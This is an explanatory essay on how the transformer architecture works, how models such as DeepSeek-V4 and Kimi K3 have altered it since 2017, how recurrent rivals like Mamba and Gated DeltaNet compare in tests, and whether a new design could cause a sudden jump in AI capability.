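# Architectural stasis since the 2017 transformer and the prospect of a sudden jump in AI capability

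## Neural network architectures and how the transformer works

The transformer is a neural network architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, a Google paper on machine translation. Almost all leading AI models are still based on the transformer. A neural network's architecture specifies which operations the network applies to its input and in what order. Engineers choose the architecture before training, and training then sets the numbers used in those operations.

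### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most common English words are one token each, while text in other languages is split more finely. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. To transform these vectors, each layer multiplies them by parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

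The parameters start out random. In pretraining, the network receives ordinary text, mostly from the web, and assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The error on that token is −ln p. If the text is "So long and thanks for all" and the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, the error is 0.82. If it gives "all" a probability of only 0.04, the error is 3.2. An algorithm works backward from the error through the layers (backpropagation) to calculate which way to change each parameter to lower the error, then moves every parameter a small step in that direction. It repeats this many thousands of times.

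Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p over text that the network did not train on, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. A lower loss is better. A network that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the whole process takes. By the usual estimate, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, it comes to

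C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token on the way forward, and the backward pass costs about twice as much again. For Llama 3.1 405B the formula gives roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Two models with identical architectures can differ greatly in ability, because ability also depends on the training data, the optimizer (the rule that turns error signals into parameter changes), and other training settings, such as the size of each step and the number of texts the network processes at once. It also depends on the stages that follow pretraining, which Jurafsky and Martin list as instruction tuning on examples of questions and good answers, preference alignment on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning on problems with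 checkable solutions.

Changing a network's proportions affects its performance surprisingly little. Kaplan and colleagues varied the shape of their transformers while holding the number of parameters roughly constant. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. So "a new architecture" here means new operations or a new way of connecting them, not just a transformer with more layers or wider ones.

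### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

Before 2017 the standard network for text was the recurrent network, or RNN. It reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward, a vector h of fixed length. At step t it combines the vector of the current token, xₜ, with the memory from the step before:

hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ)

U and W are tables of parameters that stay the same at every step, and g is a simple nonlinear function such as tanh. The network predicts the next token from hₜ alone.

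In principle hₜ can hold information from the beginning of the text, but simple RNNs quickly lose it. Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence "The flights the airline was canceling were full", in which "were" must agree with "flights", five words back, despite the singular "airline" in between. It is hard to train a network to bridge such gaps because the error signal must pass back through every intervening step and is multiplied at each one. The signal can therefore shrink toward zero, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. If each multiplication shrinks it by a tenth, less than a thirty-thousandth of it is left after a hundred steps.

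The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, eases that problem with a second memory vector, c, and a set of gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step from the current token and the previous h. Multiplying another vector by it, entry by entry (written ⊙), keeps some entries and erases others:

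cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f controls how much of the old memory the cell keeps. The add gate i controls how much of the new candidate information g goes in, and the output gate o controls how much of the memory the rest of the network can use at this step. When f is close to 1, old content passes forward nearly unchanged, and the error signal passes back nearly unchanged too.

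Gates did not remove the need to process tokens in order, however. An LSTM needs hₜ₋₁ to compute hₜ, so a text of a thousand tokens takes a thousand sequential steps, regardless of how many processors are available. Engineers can train on many texts in parallel, but Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that limited memory restricts how many when the texts are long.

The LSTM's other weakness is its fixed-size memory. The vectors c and h have the same length after ten thousand tokens as after ten, and whatever they do not retain is lost. This caused problems in translation, where early systems used one RNN to compress the source sentence into a single vector and another to generate the translation from it. Jurafsky and Martin describe that vector as a bottleneck through which the sentence's entire meaning had to pass. Researchers got around it by letting the second network draw on all the intermediate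 states of the first, with weights that changed for every output word, a method they called attention. Attention was at that point an addition to a recurrent network, and Vaswani and colleagues later used it without the recurrence.

### Attention, with numbers

Attention is the operation by which each position in a text takes a weighted average of information from other positions. The network multiplies each token's vector by three separate tables of parameters and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines the weight, and the values are what the network averages. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all tokens as the rows of matrices Q, K and V gives the formula

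Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, one number for each pair of positions. The d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Softmax turns a row of scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and add up to one.

The text "Anna lost her" has three tokens. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the third token's query is (2, 0, 2, 0), so its dimension d is 4 and √d is 2.

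| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| lost | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |
| her | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |

The output for "her" is 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (5, 5), or about (7.9, 2.1). Most of it comes from "Anna", which would help the next layers determine whose things went missing. In a real network, training sets these numbers by adjusting the three tables until the queries and keys produce weights that lower the loss.

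Dividing by √d helps keep the error signal from fading during training. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push softmax toward putting all the weight on one token. Small changes in the parameters then make almost no difference to the output, so the error signal fades. Language models also need a mask, which sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity when the model computes the output for a position, so that those positions get a weight of zero. Otherwise the network could copy the next token instead of predicting it.

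One set of weights can express only one pattern of relevance, so transformers run several attention operations, or heads, side by side. The 2017 model had eight, each with its own query, key and value tables, and then joined their outputs.

### The transformer block

A transformer is a stack of near-identical blocks; Jurafsky and Martin give 12 to 96 or more as the usual range. Each block contains an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, which handles every position separately:

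FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

The feed-forward layer expands each token's vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original model), replaces every negative entry with zero, and shrinks the vector back to its old length. Attention moves information between positions, and the feed-forward layer then processes the information at each position. In the standard proportions, attention has 4d² parameters per block and the feed-forward layer has 8d², where d is now the full length of a token's vector. The feed-forward layer therefore holds two thirds of a block's parameters, even though the design is famous for attention.

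Two smaller components help a deep stack of layers train. A residual connection adds each layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to compute a correction to the vector, and error signals have a direct route back through dozens of blocks. Normalization rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread, which keeps the numbers in a range where training works well. The 2017 design normalized after each layer, while most later designs normalize before it.

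Attention alone does not account for word order, because a weighted average does not depend on the order of its terms. The original transformer therefore added a vector encoding each token's position to that token's vector. After the last layer, a matrix multiplication and a softmax turn the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

### Parallel training and quadratic cost

Nothing in a block requires the result for position 5 before the work on position 6 can start. During training the full text is available from the beginning, and the mask keeps later tokens out of each prediction. A transformer can therefore compute its predictions for all positions of a text in one pass, as a few large matrix multiplications, which are what graphics processors do best. Only the blocks have to run in order. (This holds for training. When a model writes, each new token becomes part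 of the input for the next, and the work is sequential again.)

Vaswani and colleagues compared the two kinds of layer for a text of n tokens with vectors of length d:

| | Attention layer | Recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|
| Operations grow with | n² · d | n · d² |
| Steps that must run one after another | constant | n |
| Steps between the two most distant tokens | constant | n |

As the top row shows, the transformer needs much more computation for long texts. Every token needs a score against every other, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many scores. In every head of every layer, 1,000 tokens need a million scores and 100,000 tokens need ten billion. The mask halves these numbers, but they still grow with the square of the text's length. The transformer also stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, rather than relying on a fixed-size memory that could overflow,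 so the memory it needs grows with the text.

For short texts, the quadratic term adds little computation. Kaplan and colleagues' operation count implies that the part of the computation that depends on text length equals the rest only when the text length n reaches about 12 times the vector size d. With vectors of 4,000 numbers, that is 48,000 tokens. For the sentences used in 2017, attention took less computation than the feed-forward layer. For an agent that works through a large body of code, attention can take the largest share, and much of the search for alternatives has aimed at reducing the quadratic term.

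### Scaling laws

The loss of a transformer falls smoothly as training compute grows. A simple formula, a scaling law, describes the fall:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

L is the pretraining loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because even the best reader can't predict every word of a text. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) called E the irreducible loss and the rest of L the reducible loss. A sets the size of the reducible loss at a given amount of compute, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

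Kaplan and colleagues fitted the curve without the term E and found a small exponent α, about 0.05. With that exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

These are fits to experiments, and they can mislead. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into larger models, with the number of parameters growing as C to the power 0.73. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent near 0.5, with data growing as fast as parameters, and the field changed its practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local description whose exponents may differ between regimes. Researchers have not agreed on why the curve has this form. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) examines one popular idea, that it reflects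 power laws already present in language, such as the way a few words account for most of any text.

In this formula, a better architecture could lower A or raise α. With α at 0.05, cutting A by a tenth would reduce the loss about as much as using eight times the training compute, at any scale. Raising α would give an advantage that grows with scale. If α went from 0.050 to 0.055, the new design would be equivalent to doubling the compute at a thousand times the scale where the two curves cross, and to quadrupling it at a million times that scale. Increases in α seem to be rare, however. *Fast and Simplex* (2025), which proposes a modified form of attention, cites recent studies in which most new techniques shifted the loss by an offset and left the exponent unchanged.

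### The question of a jump

The transformer has dominated since 2017, while the resources around it have grown. The larger of the two main models in the 2017 paper took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, and Llama 3.1 405B took more than a million times as many. Text collections, chips, software and practical know-how have grown too, and a successor could use much of this at once. Forecasters call such a stock of ready resources an overhang. Some of them infer that a better architecture would bring a jump, meaning that capability would rise well above the previous trend, with years of ordinary progress happening in a short time. Whether they are right depends on how much a new design could improve on the transformer and how quickly the improvement would reach working systems.

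## What has and has not changed in the transformer since 2017

The claim that AI architecture has stood still since 2017 can mean that models still use the same block, the same core operation (attention), or the same paradigm, in which a large network learns by predicting tokens. As of late 2026 the first claim is false, because engineers have replaced or altered nearly every part of the block. Every leading model whose design is public still uses attention, although in some of them most layers now use a different operation. Models also still follow the same paradigm, but that is hardly a claim about architecture, because an LSTM that predicts tokens would fit it too.

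The changes to the block matter for the prospect of a jump because a successor would have to beat the transformer of 2026. That transformer already includes the gains from improving the parts, so a new design cannot produce those gains again.

### Changes inside the block

Deep stacks of 2017-style blocks, which normalize after each layer, often diverged in training unless engineers raised the step size slowly and chose the starting parameters carefully. Most later designs normalize before each layer, which leaves the residual connection uninterrupted through the whole stack. *Rethinking the Primitives*, a research blog post that proposes a third arrangement, notes that GPT-3, Llama and Mistral models all normalize first, and argues that their developers accepted slightly worse performance in exchange for reliable training. Many models also use a simpler formula, RMSNorm, which divides a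 vector by the root mean square of its entries without subtracting the mean.

Rotary position encoding replaced the position vectors that the original transformer added to its tokens. It rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. A query at position 7 turns by 7θ and a key at position 4 by 4θ, so their dot product depends on position only through the difference, 3θ. Attention can then respond to the distance between two tokens, wherever they appear in the text. The method doesn't by itself let a model handle texts much longer than those it was trained on, but engineers can extend the range by rescaling the angles and training further on longer texts.

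The feed-forward layer gained a gate, much like the gates of an LSTM. In the common version, SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer (a co-author of the 2017 paper) proposed in 2020, the layer computes

FFN(x) = (swish(xW₁) ⊙ xW₃) W₂

where swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth relative of the old rule that set negative entries to zero. The third table of parameters, W₃, lets one product scale the other entry by entry. Models with the gate reached a lower loss for the same compute, and no one had a firm theory of why. The gate isn't free, however. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, suggests replacing SwiGLU with something that needs no exponentials or divisions, because these hold up the chip between matrix multiplications.

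DeepSeek has changed even the residual connection. Its V4 models carry four vectors per token through the stack instead of one. Before each layer, learned weights combine the four vectors into a single input. Afterward, other weights spread the output back over the four vectors, and a small matrix mixes them. Training often became unstable when the mixing matrices were unrestricted, so DeepSeek requires each matrix to have no negative entries and rows and columns that each sum to one. This prevents repeated mixing from amplifying the signal.

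### Less memory for keys and values

A transformer stores keys and values as it generates text, and this KV cache can fill a chip's memory before computation becomes the limit. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. *DeepSeek-V4* describes eight sets, with 128 numbers in each key and each value, as a common configuration. At two bytes per number, that takes 4,096 bytes per token in every layer, or about 176 gigabytes for a million tokens in a 43-layer model.

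Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model, shrinks the cache further. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) describes it as projecting keys and values into a smaller shared representation, which is all the model caches. Later DeepSeek models also merge the entries of neighboring tokens and store them at lower precision. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a September 2026 model, the part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, or less than a gigabyte for a million tokens. That is 437 times less than in the company's first model.

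That model also changes how the layers connect. Its upper 20 layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20, instead of each computing them from the layer just below. Most prompt tokens can therefore skip the upper half of the network. The model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, which suits agents that read far more than they write.

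### Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward layer in a block with many smaller ones, called experts. A router multiplies each token's vector by a table of parameters to get one score per expert. The token passes through the few experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. Shazeer and colleagues had put experts between LSTM layers in early 2017, shortly before the transformer was introduced.

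Each block of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, has 384 such experts, from which the router picks six for each token, plus one more that every token uses. Each expert contains three tables of 7,168 × 3,072 parameters. Across all blocks, this comes to about 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, but each token uses only 49 billion parameters in total.

This gives a model far more room to store what it has learned without a proportional increase in computation. The estimate C ≈ 6 · N · D still applies if N counts only the parameters that a token uses. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took roughly 10²⁵ operations. That is about a quarter of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, even though V4-Pro has four times as many parameters in total.

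Almost every flagship model with a public design now uses a mixture-of-experts design, according to Bojian Yin's essay *When Architecture Becomes Infrastructure* (2026). The share of parameters used for each token has been falling, from about 5.5% in DeepSeek-V3 to 3.2% in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and 3.1% in V4-Pro. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token and picks 16 of 896 experts, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

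Experts also make training less stable. A router may send most tokens to a few experts, so DeepSeek adds a correction to each expert's score and adjusts it after every step according to how many tokens the expert received. The loss still spiked occasionally during the V4 runs. The team traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. Choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters helped, as did capping some values inside SwiGLU. *DeepSeek-V4* states that nobody fully understands why these fixes work. Much of the progress since 2017 has come from this kind of trial and error.

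### Sparse attention

The changes so far leave attention itself alone: each token still weighs every earlier token. Sparse attention lets it weigh only some of them. The difficulty is choosing the right ones cheaply, since a full comparison would cost as much as the attention it was meant to avoid. DeepSeek's answer is an indexer, a small scoring network inside the attention layer. At the end of a text of one million tokens, V4-Pro handles the next token as follows:

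1. The layer has already merged the keys and values of every 4 tokens into one entry by a learned weighted average, which leaves 250,000 entries. The same vector serves as both key and value.
2. It has also made a shorter index key for each entry, with 128 numbers instead of 512.
3. From the current token's vector, the indexer computes 64 small queries q₁ … q₆₄, each with its own weight w.
4. It scores every entry s with the formula Iₛ = Σₕ wₕ · max(0, qₕ · kₛ), where kₛ is the entry's index key.
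5. It keeps the 1,024 entries with the highest scores and ignores the rest.
6. Ordinary softmax attention, with 128 heads, runs over those entries and over the 128 most recent tokens, which the layer stores uncompressed.

The uncompressed window is kept because recent tokens tend to matter most, and because a token can't attend to its own group of four until the group is complete. These layers alternate with layers that merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the entries, of which there are roughly 7,800 in a million-token context. At that length, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor V3.2, which already had an indexer but did not merge tokens.

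The quadratic term has shrunk but not disappeared. Step 4 still scores every entry, so the number of index scores still grows with the square of the text's length. Each score takes little computation, though. Step 4 takes about 32 times fewer multiplications than comparing the token with all million others at the full size of V4-Pro's heads, and it runs at 4-bit precision. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reduces the scanning further. Some of its layers reuse an earlier layer's selection, and some indexers search only a pool that an earlier indexer selected. Going from 4,000 tokens to a million raises that model's computation per written token by only a quarter. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) tries another method, in which the model specifies which parts of the text the indexer should scan.

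Subquadratic, a small company in Miami, announced in 2026 that it had removed the quadratic term. Like DeepSeek's model, its model picks the relevant tokens afresh for each input, but the company claims that the computation needed to pick them grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Verdict, a business technology site, reported reactions that ranged from the biggest breakthrough since the transformer to "the Theranos of AI". A former OpenAI researcher thought the model was almost certainly an existing open model with sparse attention added by further training, and the company has since conceded that it did not train the model from scratch. The data firm Appen tested the model and reported near-perfect retrieval from texts of 6 and 12 million tokens and coding scores at the frontier level. Those results suggest that the product is useful, but they don't show how the computation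 needed for selection grows, which is the part of the claim that would distinguish the design from DeepSeek's. The model still uses attention even if the claim is right.

Yin sorts the flagship models of early 2026 into those with sparse or compressed attention, those that still use full attention (including Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5), and hybrids, which replace most attention layers with recurrent ones. Moonshot switched from full attention in Kimi K2.5 to a hybrid in Kimi K3, where 69 of the 93 layers are recurrent and 24 use attention. If "the same core operation" means that attention does all the mixing between positions, the claim is already false for some of the best open models. It is true only in the looser sense that they all still use some attention.

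### A 2017 model and a 2026 model compared

The table compares the smaller of the two main models in the 2017 paper with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| | 2017 transformer | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 65 million | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion used per token |
| Blocks | 6 to read the source text, 6 to write the translation | 61 in a single stack |
| Length of a token's vector | 512 | 7,168 |
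| Attention heads | 8, each with its own keys and values | 128, all sharing one set |
| What attention reads | every token | in alternating layers, 1,024 selected groups of 4 tokens or all groups of 128; always the last 128 tokens |
| Feed-forward layer | one, 2,048 wide | 385 experts, each 3,072 wide, 7 used per token |
| Activation | negative entries set to zero | SwiGLU |
| Position | vector added to each token | rotation of part of each query and key |
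| Normalization | after each layer, with the mean subtracted | before each layer, RMSNorm |
| Residual connection | one vector per token | four vectors, mixed at each layer |
| Optimizer | Adam | Muon for most parameters |
| Vocabulary | about 37,000 tokens | about 128,000 tokens |
| Typical or maximum text | a sentence | 1 million tokens |

The 2017 transformer and DeepSeek-V4 differ in almost every row of the table, but they share a basic design. Both alternate softmax attention with feed-forward layers, connect the layers through a residual stream and train on all positions of a text in parallel. *DeepSeek-V4* describes its models as retaining the transformer architecture.

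V4-Pro's architecture, defined as the operations a network applies and their order, differs from the 2017 model's. It is still reasonable to call V4-Pro a transformer, because engineers reached it through many separate substitutions, each of which they could test and drop if it failed. Developers could adopt some substitutions and skip others, and the benefits arrived over several years. A design that had to replace the common plan all at once would be a different kind of change.

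Pretraining has changed less than the network. V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens to predict the next token, with an added objective of predicting the one after that. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped the added objective during its main network's pretraining. The main departure from next-token prediction is the diffusion language model, which starts from noise and recovers a whole passage in parallel. Inception's Mercury 2, released in early 2026, generates more than a thousand tokens per second this way, but Yin judges that pure diffusion models still clearly trail on reasoning tests.

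### Closed models

All of this evidence comes from companies that publish their designs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the architectures of their leading models, which are ahead of the open ones. Yin says it is widely assumed that the closed models contain nothing exotic, and finds this consistent with their prices and response times. But this evidence is indirect. Sparse attention and recurrent layers both make long texts cheaper to process, so a low price is not enough to identify which of them a company uses.

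In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on the open Olmo models, put the chance that at least one of the three frontier models is a recurrent hybrid at about 50%, and called this "a total guess". If someone that close to the field can do no better, outsiders can't know how much attention the strongest models still use, or how much of their recent progress came from architecture. A leading company could already be benefiting from a better design that it hasn't published. In that case, the stasis would be only in published architectures, and part of the jump that forecasters expect would already be in the trend.

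### How long earlier architectures lasted

Nine years is a long time for an architecture to lead its field, though the comparison depends on whether the count starts when an architecture was invented or when it took the lead. LSTMs date from 1997 but led in language only from about 2014, when they began to win at machine translation, until transformers overtook them in 2017 and 2018. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, date from the late 1980s and led in computer vision from 2012, when one won the ImageNet recognition contest by a wide margin, until about 2021, when vision transformers caught up. The transformer has therefore led in language about twice as long as the LSTM did, and about as long as convolutional networks led in vision.

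Convolutional networks remain in wide use despite losing their lead, and the recurrent layers in today's hybrid models descend from the same family as the LSTM. But the newest systems have moved further toward the transformer. For example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash processes images with a vision transformer, and its engineers removed the one convolution that a standard vision transformer contains, partly because it did not suit their optimizer.

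### The Frankle–Rush bet

In 2022 Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard and the training company MosaicML, and Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, made a public bet on how long the transformer would last. Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most language benchmarks at the start of 2027, and Rush bet against it. The Manifold market *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the proposition.

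On Stanford's CS224U podcast in 2022, Rush explained the reasoning behind the bet. While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, Rush had concluded that nothing important in the core had changed and that code from 2017 would still look familiar. S4, a new recurrent-style design, was doing well on some tasks, and Rush wanted to back the idea that a small laboratory could invent something radically new. But Rush already expected to lose, because companies that plan very large training runs years ahead avoid major changes. Frankle was more confident. "I can't wait to collect from Sasha on that bet," Frankle told the podcast Latent Space in 2023, adding that fundamental improvements in architecture are very hard to come by.

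With less than a month to go, Frankle is very likely to win. The Metaculus question *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) stood at 98% in November 2025, with 19 forecasters. The Manifold market, which uses play money, was at only 64% in April 2026. Its wording is if anything easier to satisfy, since "transformer-like" covers more than "transformer", so the lower figure probably reflects a thin market and doubt about how the two bettors will settle the terms.

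The terms of Frankle and Rush's bet matter more than any benchmark. Frankle's colleague Abhinav Venigalla said on Latent Space that much of the bet depends on what counts as attention. A trader on Manifold asked Rush about mixtures of experts and reported his answer that they count as long as the experts belong to a transformer. Rush left open the case of a diffusion model that contains transformer blocks, and said he and Frankle would have to discuss it. Another Manifold question, *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, avoids some of this ambiguity by listing the parts a transformer-like model must have, starting with multi-head self-attention.

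DeepSeek's models would pass almost any such test. Hybrids are harder to classify because they keep some attention layers but have more recurrent ones. If hybrids count as transformer-like, Rush could win only if a leading model turned out to use no attention, and there is no public evidence of one. If they do not count, the result depends on the unpublished designs of the closed models, and the two bettors may be unable to settle the bet when it comes due.

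## Why no rival architecture has displaced the transformer

The transformer's long lead has two main explanations. It may be close to the best design available, or it may be entrenched, because chips, software and expertise have developed around it and somewhat better rivals can't displace it. Tests with equal data and compute can help to show which is right. Rivals should lose these tests if the transformer is near the best, and win them but still not be widely adopted if it is entrenched. The answer affects the prospect of a sudden jump in capability, because a better design could already exist unused only if the transformer is entrenched.

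### How the main rivals work

Most serious rivals are recurrent networks, so they bring back the fixed-size memory that the transformer eliminated. But their memory is far larger than an LSTM's, and they can train on all positions of a text in parallel.

Linear attention is the simplest. It drops the softmax from the attention formula, which lets the network add up keys and values as it goes, in a single table S, instead of storing them all:

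Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜqₜ

Here vₜkₜᵀ is a table of every entry of the value multiplied by every entry of the key. Adding it to S stores the value under that key, and multiplying S by a query q reads from S. S stays the same size however long the text gets.

The drawback is that values stored under overlapping keys interfere with each other. If the network writes value a under the key (1, 0) and value b under the key (0.6, 0.8), the query (1, 0) returns a + 0.6b instead of a. Keys with d entries can point in at most d directions without overlapping, so recall becomes less accurate as the network writes more. Softmax attention keeps every entry separate and can push the weight on a wrong key close to zero.

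Newer designs manage the table better. Many shrink the old contents a little before each write. Gated DeltaNet, the most common recurrent layer in 2026 hybrids, also subtracts what the table already returns for the new key:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The network computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, reading with the same key immediately afterward returns exactly v. Writing v still degrades older entries whose keys overlap with this one.

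Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in late 2023, comes from state-space models, a type of equation that control engineers use. For one entry of the memory, the rule is

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ

Its predecessor S4 used the same a and b for every token. Mamba computes them from the current token, so it can keep an important name and ignore a filler word. Unlike an LSTM, it applies no tanh to the memory between steps, and a and b do not depend on the previous h. Two steps therefore combine into one step of the same form:

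h₂ = a₂a₁h₀ + (a₂b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

A chip can combine neighboring steps of a linear recurrence in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. A thousand steps take about ten rounds this way, which removes the LSTM's main disadvantage in training. Mamba-2 simplifies the recurrence further, so that most of the work becomes matrix multiplication.

RWKV, an open project that Bo Peng started, at first kept a running average of past values that gave less weight to more distant ones. Its later versions use a table much like Gated DeltaNet's. xLSTM comes from a group around Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM. It keeps the LSTM's forget and input gates but replaces its memory vector with a table. The version the group has scaled up computes the gates from the current token alone, so that training can run in parallel.

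*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) presents Dragon Hatchling, an architecture from the company Pathway, as a network of neurons in which each pair (i, j) has a connection strength σ(i, j). When activity Y(i) in one neuron leads to activity X(j) in another, the strength grows by Y(i) · X(j). This follows the old idea from neuroscience that neurons that fire together wire together. The version for graphics processors is a form of linear attention that uses very long vectors with few nonzero entries. It matched a GPT-2-style transformer at 10 million to 1 billion parameters on the same data, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and lacks most of the improvements in current transformers.

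### Constant memory against exact recall

All of these designs give up exact recall to keep memory use constant. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compares a transformer and a Mamba-2 model, each with about 8 billion parameters. For every token, each of the transformer's 32 layers stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each. That is 262,144 numbers per token across all layers, or half a megabyte at two bytes per number. The Mamba-2 model has 56 layers, each with a memory of 8,192 × 128 numbers, so it uses 117 megabytes at any text length. The transformer's cache exceeds that after 224 tokens.

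| Design | 4,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.1 GB | 67 GB | 524 GB |
| The same with grouped-query attention (8 sets) | 0.5 GB | 17 GB | 131 GB |
| Hybrid with 4 attention layers | 0.12 GB | 2.1 GB | 16 GB |
| Mamba-2 | 0.12 GB | 0.12 GB | 0.12 GB |

Mamba and Mamba-2, two rivals to the transformer, did worse than it on a phone-book test, in which a model had to find one person's number in a list of names and numbers. The transformer answered almost perfectly up to 4,096 tokens, the length of the longest text in its training. The Mamba models began to fail at about 500 tokens, and Mamba-2 did no better after training on three times as much text. Their wrong answers often had several digits right, which Waleffe and colleagues call fuzzy memory. Naming the person before showing the phone book helped, but the Mamba models still fell short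 of the transformer.

A fixed memory must fail on a long enough text, but current models fail long before they run out of space. A seven-digit number carries about 23 bits, so 117 megabytes could in principle hold 40 million of them. It is harder to write thousands of items into one table without damaging earlier ones, and without knowing which items a later question will need. Training also affects recall. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) compares NVIDIA's model with Codestral-Mamba, a Mamba-2 model of similar size that Mistral tuned to follow coding instructions. Codestral-Mamba was consistently more accurate, so the researchers gave it phone books of 400 entries instead of 150.

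### Tests against the transformer

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same web text. For each architecture they fitted a line to performance against compute. The plain transformer had the steepest slope, 0.54, compared with 0.25 for Performer, an early form of linear attention. Among models below a billion parameters, moving from the second-largest size to the largest cut the transformer's loss by 8.4% and Performer's by 2.7%.

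Some rivals beat the transformer at small sizes but fell behind at larger ones. The Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, had a loss of 2.45 against the transformer's 2.47 at the smallest size, but 1.55 against 1.49 at the largest. A laboratory that tests only small models could easily pick the wrong design.

However, the ranking predicted later practice poorly. Gated feed-forward layers had a slope of 0.49 and mixtures of experts only 0.23, yet both are now standard. Tay and colleagues warned that they had scaled their largest mixture of experts badly. Performer also lacked the forget gates of later designs. The study is good evidence against the rivals of 2022 but provides little evidence about those of 2026.

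Waleffe and colleagues ran a closer comparison, with the same data, settings and evaluation for every model. After 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 29% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, while the transformer scored 46%. Guessing gives 25%. When the researchers removed the lettered options and compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead, the scores were 38% and 39%. Mamba-2 had evidently learned about as many facts, but it had trouble connecting an answer to its letter. Longer training nearly closed the gap, as the results after 3.5 trillion tokens show:

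| | Attention layers | MMLU with five examples | Average of 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 32 | 50.1 | 53.2 |
| Mamba-2 | 0 | 48.7 | 54.7 |
| Hybrid | 4 | 53.6 | 55.8 |

The hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 tasks. A version trained further on long texts also solved the phone-book test perfectly beyond 150,000 tokens. In smaller experiments, loss was lowest when about 8% of the layers were attention layers. A network seems to need some attention for exact recall, but far less than the transformer has.

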